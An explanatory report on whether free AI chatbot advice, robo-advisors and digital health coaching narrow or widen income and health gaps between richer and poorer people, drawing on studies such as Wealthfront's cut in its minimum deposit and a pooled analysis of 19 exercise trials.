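# Would High-Quality AI Advice Narrow or Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor?

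## How free advice can narrow or widen a gap

Getting expert advice on money, health, schooling and business has always required a fee or the time and contacts to find someone who knows, and richer people have had more of it. Software has lowered the price. Robo-advisors, which choose and manage an investment portfolio by algorithm, charge less than human advisers. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text in reply to text, and chatbots that run on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about tax forms, rashes or loans for free. Researchers disagree about whether this most helps poorer people, who could rarely afford an adviser, or people who already have money, education and connections.

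### Gaps and effects

Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic. An outcome gap is the difference between richer and poorer people in some result, such as income, wealth, health or schooling. Researchers often group people by socioeconomic status (SES), which they usually measure by income, education, occupation or the deprivation of the area where a person lives.

The absolute gap between two groups is the difference in units such as dollars, and the relative gap is the ratio. If one household has an income of $20,000 and another has $100,000, the absolute gap is $80,000 and the relative gap is 5. If the first household then gains $1,000 and the second gains $3,000, the absolute gap grows to $82,000 but the ratio falls to about 4.9. Two writers could therefore correctly report opposite changes in inequality. At these incomes, the poorer household only has to gain more than a fifth of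 what the richer one gains for the ratio to fall.

Researchers test whether a service has an effect by comparing people who have it with similar people who do not, ideally after assigning them at random. The difference in outcome that the service causes is its treatment effect. The treatment effect within one part of the sample, such as the poorer participants, is a subgroup effect. Studies measure outcomes in different units, such as dollars, kilograms or exam marks. To pool them, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely results spread around the average. This gives a standardised mean difference. On a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

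In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to reply to an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, and gave some of them, at random, an AI assistant. Without it, participants with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations. The assistant raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which reduced the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139.

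Showing that advice helps richer people more than poorer people requires a statistical test of the difference between the two effects. A study may find a clear effect among richer participants and an uncertain one among poorer participants merely because it enrolled fewer poor people. Readers can easily mistake these results for evidence of a widening gap when the two effects are statistically indistinguishable.

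### Four steps from an offer to a gain

Suppose a bank, a clinic or a ministry offers everyone free advice. Before the offer improves anyone's life, the person has to use the service, receive sound advice, act on it, and gain from acting. Let u be the share of people with the offer who use the service (researchers call this uptake), q the share of users who receive sound advice, a the share of those who then act on it, and v the average gain to the people who act. The average gain across the whole group, users and non-users alike, is then:

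u × q × a × v, less the losses from bad advice that people follow

Each share is measured only among people who completed the previous step, so multiplying the shares gives the share who complete every step. When the shares come from different studies of different people, multiplying them assumes that they all apply to the same group.

Epidemiologists have multiplied factors in this way for two decades. In *Applying clinical epidemiological methods to health equity*, Tugwell, de Savigny and colleagues (2006) multiplied a treatment's effect under ideal conditions by access, accuracy of diagnosis, compliance by providers and adherence by patients, once for the poorest people and once for the least poor. For insecticide-treated bed nets, both groups started with a potential 20% cut in child deaths, but the final estimate was 7.7% for the least poor and 5.6% for the poorest. The poorest were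 more likely to sleep under a net if they had one (85% against 60%), but this was outweighed by how many fewer of them had one (43% against 75%). Several of these figures are guesses, and Tugwell and colleagues present them only as an illustration.

*mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion*, a review of mobile health programmes, summarises a similar model by Veinot and colleagues, in which inequality can arise from differences in access, uptake, adherence or effectiveness. Public health researchers use the term "intervention-generated inequality" when a programme widens a gap by working better for people who were already ahead.

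Under this formula, free advice can widen the dollar gap between two groups while slightly lowering the ratio of their incomes. Suppose the groups have average incomes of $20,000 and $100,000. In the poor group, 40% of people use a service, 80% of users get sound advice, half of those act on it, and acting is worth $1,000. The average gain is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $160 per person. In the rich group, 80% use the service, 90% of users get sound advice, 70% of those act on it, and acting is worth $600, for an average gain of $302. The dollar gap widens by $142, but the ratio falls from 5 to 4.975 because $160 is 0.8% of the poor group's income and $302 is only 0.3% of the rich group's.

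The table keeps the rich group as it is and lifts the poor group to the same level at one step after another.

| Change for the poor group | Gain per poor person | Change in dollar gap | Income ratio (5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160 | +$142 | 4.975 |
| Equally sound advice (q = 0.9) | $180 | +$122 | 4.970 |
| Equally likely to act (a = 0.7) | $224 | +$78 | 4.960 |
| Equal use (u = 0.8) | $320 | −$18 | 4.936 |
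| All three | $504 | −$202 | 4.892 |

Equal use is the only change that narrows the dollar gap by itself. This result follows from the invented numbers, in which the poor group's use is half the rich group's and the other differences are much smaller. A real service could lose its poorer users at a different step.

Losses from bad advice can wipe out the poor group's gain. Suppose people follow bad advice as often as good, and each piece of bad advice costs the person who follows it $4,000. The poor group then loses 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $160, which is its entire gain. The rich group loses more, $224, but still comes out $78 ahead, so the ratio now rises along with the dollar gap. Cruces and colleagues cite a real example of such losses, a field experiment in Kenya in which an AI business adviser worsened the results of entrepreneurs who were already doing badly.

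### The equaliser view

People who expect free advice to narrow gaps base their case mainly on v, the value of acting on advice. That value is the difference between what a person does with the advice and what they would have done without it. Free advice duplicates help that a family already has if it employs an accountant and has a doctor among its friends, but it gives a family with neither help it didn't have before. This is why v is higher for the poor group than for the rich group in the example above.

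Advice can narrow the gap even if poorer people use it less, or less well, as long as their advantage in v outweighs their disadvantage at the other steps. In the example it doesn't, because the rich group's lead in use, soundness and action multiplies to a factor of 3.15. Acting on the advice would have to be worth more than $1,890 to the poor group, compared with $600 to the rich group, for the dollar gap to shrink. Only evidence can show whether real differences in v are ever that large, and the answer probably differs between a tax question and a cancer scare.

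The experiment in Argentina is among the strongest evidence for this view because it compared people with different amounts of schooling on the same task. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) offers an explanation for such results. On routine, well-structured work, AI sets a ceiling of competent performance that novices move towards and experts have already reached.

### The amplifier view

The opposing argument is that people need other resources to benefit from advice. Turning advice into money or health takes cash, enough schooling to judge an answer, and free time, and richer people have more of all of these. A household with no savings can't use a recommendation to buy an index fund. So richer people may have an advantage at every step, including v. The idea goes back to two papers published within a year of each other, long before people could ask a computer for advice.

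In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis, which holds that as the mass media supply more information to a society, people of higher status absorb it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows. They did not think that less educated people end up knowing less than before, only that they learn more slowly. They used education as their measure of status and gave five reasons for the gap. Educated people read and understand more easily, already know something about the subject, have more acquaintances to discuss it with, and are readier to seek out, accept and remember such information. The fifth reason is that the newspapers that carried most science and public affairs news were written for educated readers.

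Some of the evidence came from polls that asked Americans whether humans would reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated people who thought so rose from under 20% to over 80%. Among people with only a grade-school education, it reached 38%. Tichenor and colleagues also studied a newspaper strike in 1959. On an 11-question test of current events, college-educated residents averaged 1.08 more correct answers than high-school-educated residents in a community where the paper kept printing, and 0.44 more in the community with the strike. Less news seems to have meant a smaller gap, though the two places differed in other ways and nobody had tested the residents before the strike.

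This may not apply well to personal advice. Tichenor and colleagues limited their claim to public affairs and science news of general interest, and said it might not hold for subjects with a more particular audience, such as stock prices or lawn care. Advice about a sick child or a rejected loan application also has a particular audience. They also thought that press coverage tends to fade before less educated people catch up, whereas a chatbot will still answer the question next year, and in simpler words if asked. However, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap* (2026) suggests that a new gap may open because educated users are more likely to question the answers and put them in context, though the paper assumes this difference without measuring it.

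The second source is Tudor Hart's *The Inverse Care Law* (1971), which argued from his experience as a general practitioner (GP) in a Welsh mining village that the availability of good medical care "tends to vary inversely with the need", and more so the more a country exposes medicine to market forces. Part of the problem was supply. Doctors who could choose where to work tended to choose middle-class areas, and between 1961 and 1967 the share of people in England and Wales who lived in areas short of doctors doubled from 17% to 34%. Blane, Lunan and Mercer (2025), in *Can we tackle the inverse care law in general practice?*, cite a 2022 finding that the most disadvantaged parts of England still had fewer GPs despite greater need. AI advice doesn't depend on where doctors choose to work, so it could in principle remove this part of the problem.

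Free advice would not remove the part of the gap that arises from patients. Britain's National Health Service was already free, and Tudor Hart quoted the social policy scholar Richard Titmuss, who observed after its first fifteen years that "higher income groups know how to make better use of the service". Middle-class patients were three times as likely as working-class ones to complain that doctors had not explained their illness fully. Tudor Hart doubted that they had been told less, and thought they expected more, sometimes demanded it, and usually got it. Yet his article also credits the free service with very big improvements in care for all classes. He agreed that free care for everyone would certainly reduce class differences in the use of medicine, but added that "reduction is not abolition", a point on which the two views overlap.

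Newer evidence from public health tends to support the amplifier view. *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 systematic reviews and sorted programmes by how much effort they require of the individual. Welfare payments, housing support and laws such as smoking bans require little, and they reduced health inequality most consistently. Education and behaviour-change programmes and remote care often require a great deal, and could widen inequality unless their designers tailored them to disadvantaged people. Advice belongs with the demanding programmes, because the person who asks for it must do all the work of acting on it. The evidence is uneven, however, and Hayre and colleagues gave only three of the 35 reviews their top rating for quality.

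### Whether AI works like a crane or a hammer

*Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy with physical strength to ask whether AI narrows or widens gaps between people. A crane lets a weak person lift nearly as much as a strong one, whereas a hammer or a sword increases the strong person's advantage.

According to Bigoni and colleagues, who use British data for people born between 1940 and 1984, computers widened some gaps and narrowed others. As computers spread, graduates became more productive relative to people who had stopped at high school. But within each of those education groups, people with lower cognitive ability gained ground on people with higher ability. The data cover white people born in one country, and much else changed in Britain over those decades, so the researchers do not claim to have isolated the effect of computers. They call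 the evidence on AI "fragmentary and inconclusive". They count one study, of chess players, in which the more skilled gained more, and a larger number in which the less skilled gained more.

Most experiments on AI at work sort people by how well they did the job beforehand rather than by education, and someone who does a job badly is not necessarily poor. If AI follows the pattern of computers, it could improve the work of weaker performers within every social class and still widen the gap between classes. Cruces and colleagues sorted people by education, which is a closer but still imperfect proxy for income.

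Several writers have tried to predict whether a given use of AI will narrow or widen a gap. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* argues that this depends on the complexity of the work. When work calls for judgement, experts can direct and correct the AI, while novices cannot tell a good answer from a plausible error. The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) separates prediction, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, from judgement, which assigns values to them. AI supplies prediction, so it most helps people who were bad at predicting, but where people differ in judgement, it helps those who already had good judgement. A family asking about a loan may need both a prediction of how likely the lender is to approve it and a judgement of how much to fear missing a payment.

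Skill in using AI may also create a new gap. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of how people acquire expertise with AI, found that the tools reduced differences by grades and prior knowledge but introduced a difference by this skill. If that skill turns out to follow income, the gap between rich and poor could return in a new form.

### Why a trial has to include richer people

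Many trials of advice enrol only poor people, because a charity or ministry reasonably wants to know whether a programme helps the people it serves. In the invented example, such a trial would correctly find a gain of $160 but would not measure the richer group's gain of $302. Researchers need both gains to calculate the change in the gap.

If free advice is available only to poor people, any benefit they get from it narrows the gap, because richer people gain nothing. But a free chatbot is open to everyone. *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* recounts Ceci and Papierno's claim that when a programme is open to everyone, people who start out ahead always gain more than people who start out behind. "Always" is too strong, given the result from Argentina, but their warning still applies to anyone who predicts from a success among poor participants that a general release would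 narrow the gap.

Experiments that enroll both groups still leave questions open. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the well-known workplace experiments give everyone the same task, whereas in the real economy people with different skills do different work. Similarly, richer and poorer people seldom bring an adviser the same problem. The experiments also provide the tool. Cruces and colleagues built the assistant into the screen of every participant in the treatment group and did not study who would adopt AI unprompted. Their result therefore covers what people get out of AI once they have it, but not uptake, which decided the direction of the dollar gap in the example.

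## Robo-advisors: who came when the minimum deposit fell

A change in price can show who chooses to use a service without a researcher giving it to them. In July 2015 Wealthfront, then the largest independent robo-advisor in the United States, cut its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500 without changing the rest of its service. Many people from the middle of the American wealth distribution joined, but people from the bottom fifth did not.

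### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new client starts by filling in a questionnaire. Wealthfront's covered age, income, liquid assets (money in the bank plus shares, funds and retirement accounts) and what the client would do in a few imaginary investment situations. Software then converts the answers into a risk score. Wealthfront's scores ran from 0.5 to 10 in half-point steps, and each of the 20 scores had its own portfolio. The portfolios all held the same ten exchange-traded funds (ETFs) in different proportions. An ETF is a fund that trades like a share, and each of these tracked one type of investment, such as US shares or company bonds. Older and less wealthy clients got more bonds and fewer shares.

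Price changes then move the portfolio away from its target mix. After a good year for shares, a portfolio with a target of 60% shares might hold 70%, so the software sells some shares and buys bonds to return to the target. Investors call this rebalancing. The client does not have to approve each trade.

A robo-advisor of this kind handles one of the four steps from an offer to a gain, acting on the advice (a), because the software does it for the client. It also makes the soundness of the advice (q) more equal, since two clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio whether or not they know what a bond is. Rich and poor people could still differ, mostly in uptake (u) and the value of acting (v).

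Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts under $10,000 and 0.25% a year on larger ones. Human advisers cannot afford to do this because a small account takes roughly as many hours as a large one, and they often earn a percentage of the money they manage. At 1% a year, a client with $500,000 brings in $5,000 and a client with $5,000 brings in $50, which would hardly pay for one meeting. Reuter and Schoar (2024) argue in *Demand-Side and Supply-Side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* that the cost of providing advice can restrict access as much as conflicts of interest do, although researchers have mostly studied the conflicts.

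There is some evidence from Canada that poorer households suffer when the supply of advice shrinks. *Investor Protections and Stock Market Participation* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues, 2023) finds that after five of the ten provinces tightened their oversight of financial advisers, households used less advice and moved money from mutual funds into cash. The paper's estimates suggest that advisers matter most for share ownership among households with little wealth.

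### Who joined after the cut

*Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) uses Wealthfront's records of 9,702 clients who deposited money between December 2014 and February 2016. It groups the clients by where their liquid assets would put them in the US population. The lower class is the bottom fifth, with less than $1,000. The middle class is the next two fifths, with $1,000 to $42,000, and the upper class is everyone above that. The old minimum was more than the entire liquid assets of 37% of American investors, and half of all American investors could not have met it without committing at least 30% of their liquid assets.

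Middle-class people made up about 15% of the clients who joined before the cut in the minimum deposit and 30% of those who joined after it. Upper-class people kept joining, so the middle-class share rose because more middle-class people joined. The bottom fifth stayed away throughout. Even after the cut, about 70% of new clients came from the richest two fifths of the population.

"Middle class" here refers only to savings. The middle-class newcomers had a median age of 28 and a median income of $60,000, so many of them probably had decent salaries but had not yet had time to save much, unlike families who have been short of money for decades.

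To check that the cut caused the change, Reher and Sokolinski used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in another group that the event should not have affected:

effect = (middle class after − middle class before) − (upper class after − upper class before)

Upper-class investors could already afford $5,000, so the cut should have made little difference to them. The subtraction cancels out anything that drew in both groups, such as the growing popularity of robo-advisors. The remaining difference is the effect of the cut, as long as the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

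Wealthfront's records cover only people who became clients, so the comparison is of when they joined. Roughly 70% of the middle-class clients joined after the cut in the minimum deposit, compared with about half of the upper-class ones. After adjusting for age, income and attitude to risk, Reher and Sokolinski put the difference at 14 to 15 percentage points. Among 1,901 people who had used Wealthfront's free tool for reviewing a portfolio held elsewhere, some of whom never became clients, the difference was 10.6 points. They estimate that the cut roughly doubled the number of middle-class clients but raised the total number of clients by only 13%.

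The timing supports their reading. Month by month, the two groups behaved alike until June 2015 and diverged in July. The size of first deposits is stronger evidence. Before the cut, 55% of middle-class clients opened their account with almost exactly $5,000, which suggests many would have preferred to put in less. After the cut, only 9% opened with that amount, and the median first deposit in this group fell to $2,000.

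Advertising does not seem to explain the middle-class response to the cut, although Wealthfront's spending on its television campaign peaked at $3 million a month just before it. The company spent more in wealthier areas, and middle-class people responded no more strongly in states where it advertised heavily. Wealthfront also did not simply take customers from its competitors, whose client numbers kept growing at about the same rate.

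### What the newcomers gained

Eight months of account records aren't enough to tell whether joining the robo-advisor will leave someone better off at 65, so Reher and Sokolinski built a life cycle model, which simulates a person's financial decisions from age 25 onwards. Each year the simulated person earns an uncertain wage, decides how much to spend and save, and divides the savings between a safe asset and a risky portfolio. They can manage the risky portfolio themselves or, if they can meet the minimum deposit, give it to the robo-advisor.

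The model values a year in which the person spends C at C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ set to 4. A lost dollar therefore hurts much more in a lean year than in a comfortable one. Adding up these values over a lifetime, with later years discounted by 5% a year and weighted by the chance of still being alive, gives the expected lifetime value V. Reher and Sokolinski calculated V under both minimums and converted the difference into spending:

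welfare gain = (V with $500 minimum ÷ V with $5,000 minimum)^(1/(1−γ)) − 1

The cut in the minimum deposit made people who joined because of it as well off, on average, as spending 0.77% more every year would have under the old minimum. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, that is about $300 a year.

All of this gain comes from the difference between the robo-advisor's portfolios and the ones people had built themselves. Middle-class investors who ran their own portfolios mostly held individual stocks and actively managed funds. Their expected return was 8.0% a year, against 10.2% for the matching robo portfolio, and their returns were more volatile (a standard deviation of 20.9% against 13.7%). Most of the extra volatility was risk that an investor can remove for free by owning more companies. Reher and Sokolinski tested what produced the gain by removing the robo portfolio's advantages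 one at a time, and by changing what the investor would otherwise have held.

| Version of the calculation | Welfare gain |
|---|---|
| Actual robo portfolio against actual self-managed portfolios | 0.77% |
| Robo portfolio with no better diversification | 0.22% |
| Robo portfolio with no extra exposure to bonds | 0.20% |
| Robo portfolio that does not adjust to age | 0.34% |
| Robo portfolio that does not adjust to wealth | 0.37% |
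| Investor would otherwise have held a stock index fund | 0.72% |
| Investor would otherwise have held a target-date fund | 0.23% |

The last row matters because investors could already buy target-date funds, which move from shares to bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. Vanguard, a large fund company, offered one with a minimum of $1,000. Somebody who would otherwise have bought one gained less than a third as much from the robo-advisor, so most of the benefit was available elsewhere to anyone with $1,000 who knew to look for it.

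People aged 56 to 65 gained 1.68%, about three times as much as people aged 25 to 35, who gained 0.58%. People aged 36 to 55 gained only 0.59%, although Reher and Sokolinski describe the bigger winners as middle-aged. Younger people gained less because they had more future wages to save from. A 25-year-old with $6,000 would soon have saved enough to join under the old minimum anyway, and in the simulation spends only about 3% of their working life waiting. A 55-year-old with the same savings spends about half of their remaining working years shut out.

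Few people like that 55-year-old signed up. The average gain of 0.77% is weighted to match the US population, which has many older people with small savings, but Wealthfront's new middle-class clients were 30 on average. They probably gained closer to 0.58%, the figure for young people.

Within the middle class, poorer newcomers gained more, as the equaliser view would predict. Those with $1,000 to $6,000 gained 1.21%, while those with $6,000 to $42,000 gained 0.52%. However, the model overpredicted how many people from the poorer group would join. It predicted that the middle class as a whole would make up 43% of newcomers, but the real share was about 30%. Something other than the minimum deposit seems to have kept away some of the people with the most to gain.

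### Reuter's objections

The economist Jonathan Reuter discussed a draft of the paper at a conference in May 2022, when the estimated gain was still 2%. In Reuter (2022), *Discussion of “Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management”*, he praised the work but was puzzled that moving $2,000 out of $18,000 in savings could make anyone 2% better off. He asked about the model's assumptions for the other $16,000, since people in the model could not both use the robo-advisor and manage some risky investments themselves. The published model keeps this restriction, on the grounds that doing both would rarely be worthwhile, but its estimated gain is less than half the draft's.

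His other main objection is that the data came from Wealthfront's clients, who had heard of robo-advisors, trusted them and expected to benefit. The gain to such people, which economists call the effect of treatment on the treated, can be much larger than the average gain across everyone who could have joined. Middle-class households may distrust algorithms or overrate their own portfolios, and either would keep u low. About 1,600 middle-class accounts opened in the eight months after the cut, out of tens of millions of middle-class households. Averaged over all those households, even a 2% gain to the people who joined would have been too small to see.

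Reuter also pointed out that most middle-class households had no access to robo-advice inside their employer's retirement plan, which limits the service to their much smaller taxable accounts. He asked why people who could tell that a robo-advisor would beat their own stock picks had not noticed that a target-date fund would too. Reher and Sokolinski accept part of the point about selection. They say the clients they studied were probably more sophisticated than the average American, so their estimate of participation is an upper bound for the general population. But they consider their estimate of the welfare gain a lower bound, because less sophisticated people would start from worse portfolios.

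### Whether small accounts pay

Wealthfront earned no management fee on a $2,000 account. Its press releases described the cut in the minimum deposit as a bet that customers with little money would eventually have enough to be profitable. That is a reasonable bet on a 28-year-old earning $60,000 but a poor one on somebody who will never have much to invest. Its competitor Betterment charged $3 a month on accounts under $10,000 unless the customer deposited $100 every month. On a $500 account, the fee comes to 7.2% a year, which is most of a normal return on shares.

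Several large banks have since given up similar services. Wikipedia's article *Robo advisor* reports that Goldman Sachs sold its Marcus Invest platform to Betterment in 2024, that JPMorgan discontinued its automated investing product, and that UBS announced it would close its Advice Advantage service. The banks may have had reasons other than small accounts. But a free service for people with $500 depends on revenue from people with far more, and a company can withdraw it when its plans change.

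### Who signs up and who gains after signing up

Wealth can make a person more likely to sign up but reduce how much they benefit. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) found roughly this pattern at a brokerage firm in India, in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*. The firm gave its clients a free tool that worked out better proportions for the stocks they owned, suggested up to 15 others, and let them place all the trades with one click. Users were demographically similar to non-users, but they had more money with the firm and traded more. Users averaged 186 trades and non-users 122, according to the 2018 working-paper version.

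Among the users, those with the least diversified portfolios benefited. Clients with one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their returns improved. Clients with more than ten stocks traded more and paid more in fees, but their average returns did not improve.

Clients chose when to use the tool, so something else in their lives might have changed at the same time. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore looked at days when the firm's human advisers phoned clients to promote it, and compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who did not pick up. Poorly diversified clients still bought more stocks, but the fall in volatility seen in the simpler before-and-after comparison disappeared, so the evidence that the tool made people's savings safer is weak. The phone comparison is also flawed because, among clients who answered, it includes only those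 who agreed to try the tool.

Rossi and Utkus (2024), in *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, studied more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments and then joined Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services between 2015 and 2017. In this service, software runs the portfolio and a human adviser explains the plan, for a fee of 0.30% a year or less. After clients joined, the share of their money in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, and the share in cash fell from 19% to 2%. Their Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, rose by 16%, almost entirely because risk fell.

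The Vanguard clients who gained most had previously held few shares, index funds or foreign investments. They were also the most likely to sign up and the least likely to quit. In India, by contrast, the keenest users were already active and relatively successful investors. Rossi and Utkus suggest that contact with a human adviser may have helped Vanguard attract and keep clients. They call their results descriptive because people chose whether to join.

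Vanguard's clients were not poor, since their median portfolio was worth $407,652. "Poorly diversified" describes how people invest and can apply to someone with $400,000 in cash. Both studies therefore show that robo-advice can narrow differences in skill among investors, but they don't show that it narrows the gap between people with wealth and people without it.

The best case that robo-advice reduces inequality comes from France, where Amundi, a large asset manager, added a robo-advisor to the savings plans it runs for employers. Everyone in these plans already had an account, often a small one. In Bianchi and Brière (2026), *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, a "poor" investor has €845 in the plan and a "rich" one €16,800. Annual returns rose by 3.45 percentage points for poor investors who subscribed and by 2.03 points for rich ones. Poor investors who began signing up were also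 more likely to finish. Combining the two results, Bianchi and Brière calculate that the gap in returns between rich and poor shrank by 37%, from 2.27 points to 1.43.

That figure is much too high for the workforce as a whole. It uses sign-up rates of 45% for poor investors and 35% for rich ones, which are inflated because the sample includes every subscriber but only 20,000 of the 175,342 people who began to sign up and then stopped. Only about 2% of employees with access to the service subscribed, so the difference in returns across the whole workforce can have narrowed by only a few per cent. Some of the extra return also came from taking more risk, since the robo-advisor moved poorer savers further into shares. (Brière works for Amundi.) Even so, the pattern is the reverse of India's. People with small balances were more willing than others to take the advice when an employer had already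 opened the account and paid money into it.

### Advice about assets needs assets

The bottom fifth of Americans stayed away from Wealthfront because they could not spare the $500 minimum deposit. A person with $800 who deposits $500 has $300 left for a broken car or a late paycheque. In Reher and Sokolinski's model, too, the poorest investors decline because even $500 is more than they should put at risk. More than a third of Americans lack the savings to cover a $400 expense, according to ideas42's *Improving Credit Counseling and Debt Management Plan Outcomes*, so cutting the minimum to zero would do little for them.

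Portfolio advice is also worth more in dollars to people with larger portfolios. The robo-advisor's advantage in expected return was about 2.3 percentage points a year, which is worth $11.50 on $500, $46 on $2,000 and $9,200 on $400,000. If every investor used such a service and gained the same percentage, the relative wealth gap between them would stay the same, but the absolute gap would grow, and people with nothing to invest would fall further behind.

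Poorer households need other kinds of advice and seem to know it. People with fragile finances want more debt counselling than others do and less of every other type of advice, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Why Do So Few Individuals Seek Professional Financial Advice* (2017). Fox-Dichter, Ryan and colleagues (2020) note in *Strategies for debt reduction* that debts can be three times as large relative to income in low-income households as in high-income ones.

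Software can give good advice about debt, because the right answer does not depend on forecasts or on a person's taste for risk. Somebody with several loans should make every minimum payment, to avoid late fees, and put whatever is left towards the loan with the highest interest rate. *Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice* (Chak, Croxson and colleagues, 2022) ran a randomised trial of a tool that does this, with 3,423 British adults. In one problem, participants had £1,000 to divide between loans at 22.5%, 45.9% and 49.5%. The best division led to £28.81 of interest that month and the worst to £45.57.

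Without help, participants missed 21.9% of the savings they could have made. For an American family with the average credit card debt of $6,270, mistakes on that scale would cost about $222 a year, nearly five times what the robo-advisor's higher return was worth on a typical $2,000 deposit. Among people who used the free tool, the share of savings missed fell by 19.6 percentage points, to almost nothing. Participants turned the tool down in about a quarter of the problems where it was free, so the average improvement among everyone with access was only 14.6 points.

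People with low financial literacy and weak arithmetic gained most from the tool. They also wanted it more, so u and v both favoured the people who were behind. However, Chak and colleagues measured literacy rather than income, and the loans were hypothetical. The tool also didn't teach users much. Boston College (2025) reports that once the researchers took it away, users again made common mistakes, such as sending the same amount to every credit card. A household would therefore need the advice every month while it had debts.

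Advice about debt can also take money to follow, though less than advice about shares. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues studied a nudge for credit card holders to pay more than the minimum. It did not significantly reduce their debt, and the best explanation was that many of them often had no cash to spare. Such people can still benefit from advice on how to divide a payment between debts, but not from advice to pay more.

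Advice about fees and benefits requires even less savings. Somebody who switches away from an account with a $3 monthly charge saves $36 a year, however little is in it. A family can also gain by claiming a benefit it did not know about, and because benefits usually go to people on low incomes, v is highest for the people who are behind. Investment robo-advisors require a deposit and offer little help with such questions, whereas a chatbot will at least attempt an answer.

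## Digital health coaching: larger effects for better-off participants

A robo-advisor can buy the funds it recommends, but digital health coaching leaves acting on the advice (a) entirely to the user, who needs time, energy and somewhere safe to exercise. In 19 randomised trials of digital exercise programmes, better-off participants became more active, while any benefit to poorer participants was too small to detect.

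### What a digital coach does

Most programmes ask people to set a goal, such as a number of steps a day, and to record their progress. A website or app compares the record with the goal, gives feedback, and sends reminders by text, email or phone notification. Some programmes add a human coach, who talks to participants by phone or in person. The reminders are push advice, which people receive without asking, whereas a chatbot that answers medical questions gives pull advice, which people have to seek out.

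The programmes that researchers class as digital coaching vary a good deal. In one trial, Finnish office workers got an hour-long introductory meeting, a pedometer, a logbook and a monthly email. In another, young Australian men got a website, a wristband that tracked their activity, weekly group sessions, a private Facebook group and a resistance band.

### Nineteen trials of exercise programmes

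In *The effectiveness of digital interventions for increasing physical activity*, Western, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) pooled 19 randomised trials in which the control group got no digital coaching. They obtained the original data for most of the trials so they could calculate separate effects for participants of low and high socioeconomic status.

The programmes raised physical activity by 0.06 standard deviations among low-SES participants (95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance: −0.08 to 0.20) and by 0.34 among high-SES participants (0.22 to 0.45). On a bell-shaped distribution, these effects would move an average low-SES person from the 50th percentile of their group to the 52nd, and an average high-SES person to the 63rd percentile of theirs.

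Richer people also exercise more to begin with. Western and colleagues cite a British survey in which about 50% of adults in the most deprived fifth met the recommended level of activity, compared with 68% in the least deprived fifth. If everyone in both groups took part in such a programme, the pooled effects held for them, and activity followed a bell-shaped distribution, the shares would rise to about 52% and 79%. The gap would grow from 18 to 27 percentage points, and the ratio from 1.36 to 1.51.

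The difference between the two effects is 0.34 − 0.06 = 0.28. Its uncertainty depends on the standard error of each estimate, which is the width of the 95% interval divided by 3.92. This comes to 0.071 for low-SES participants and 0.059 for high-SES participants. Then:

standard error of the difference = √(0.071² + 0.059²) = 0.092

95% interval for the difference = 0.28 ± 1.96 × 0.092, or 0.10 to 0.46

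The interval excludes zero, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference, though the true difference could be as small as 0.10. The calculation treats the two estimates as independent, which is reasonable because nobody belonged to both groups. The analysis included more low-SES participants (1,317) than high-SES participants (1,023), so a shortage of poorer participants does not explain the result.

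### Weaknesses in the comparison

The trials defined "low SES" differently. Western and colleagues divided participants by education in nine trials, by income in six, by deprivation, poverty line or social group in three, and by occupation in one. An income of $74,000 counted as low in a Los Angeles trial, while a family income of $31,000 counted as high in a Quebec trial. More than 90% of the Finnish office workers had a higher education, which left about 18 people in the low group. However, sorting people badly usually makes a real difference between groups look smaller, and seems unlikely to create a difference where none exists.

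Missing data are a bigger worry. Western and colleagues requested data for 49 papers that might have qualified, but for 30 of them the researchers could not supply the data or did not reply. The result would be biased if researchers whose programmes had failed poorer people were more or less likely to share their data. Many had never split their results by SES, so they probably did not know whether their programmes had worked less well for poorer people. Western and colleagues found no signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, but this check cannot detect bias in which researchers supplied data.

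The two pools also contain slightly different trials. All 19 trials contributed low-SES participants, but only 16 contributed high-SES ones, partly because one trial enrolled only low-income mothers. If the three extra programmes were unusually weak, some of the difference in effect would be due to the programmes rather than participants' SES.

Poor people who join a trial may also differ from other poor people. *Digital health interventions for all* (Krukowski, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes how studies lose disadvantaged people at each stage, from advertising to the final follow-up. It cites an analysis of 80 trials, 30% of which required volunteers to prove they could stick to certain tasks before enrolling. Poorer people who get through these stages are probably more motivated than those who don't, so even an effect of 0.06 might overstate the benefit for the population as a whole.

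The search for trials ended in March 2020, before LLM chatbots existed in their present form. Some of the programmes consisted of little more than a pedometer and a calendar. Western and colleagues found no sign that programmes with more techniques worked better for either group, which is weak evidence against the idea that a more sophisticated coach would help poorer users. But none of these programmes could discuss with users why they had missed a week.

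The analysis by Western and colleagues also does not show whether poorer participants benefited less because they used the programmes less (u), or because they used them as much but changed their habits less (a).

### Diet, alcohol and smoking

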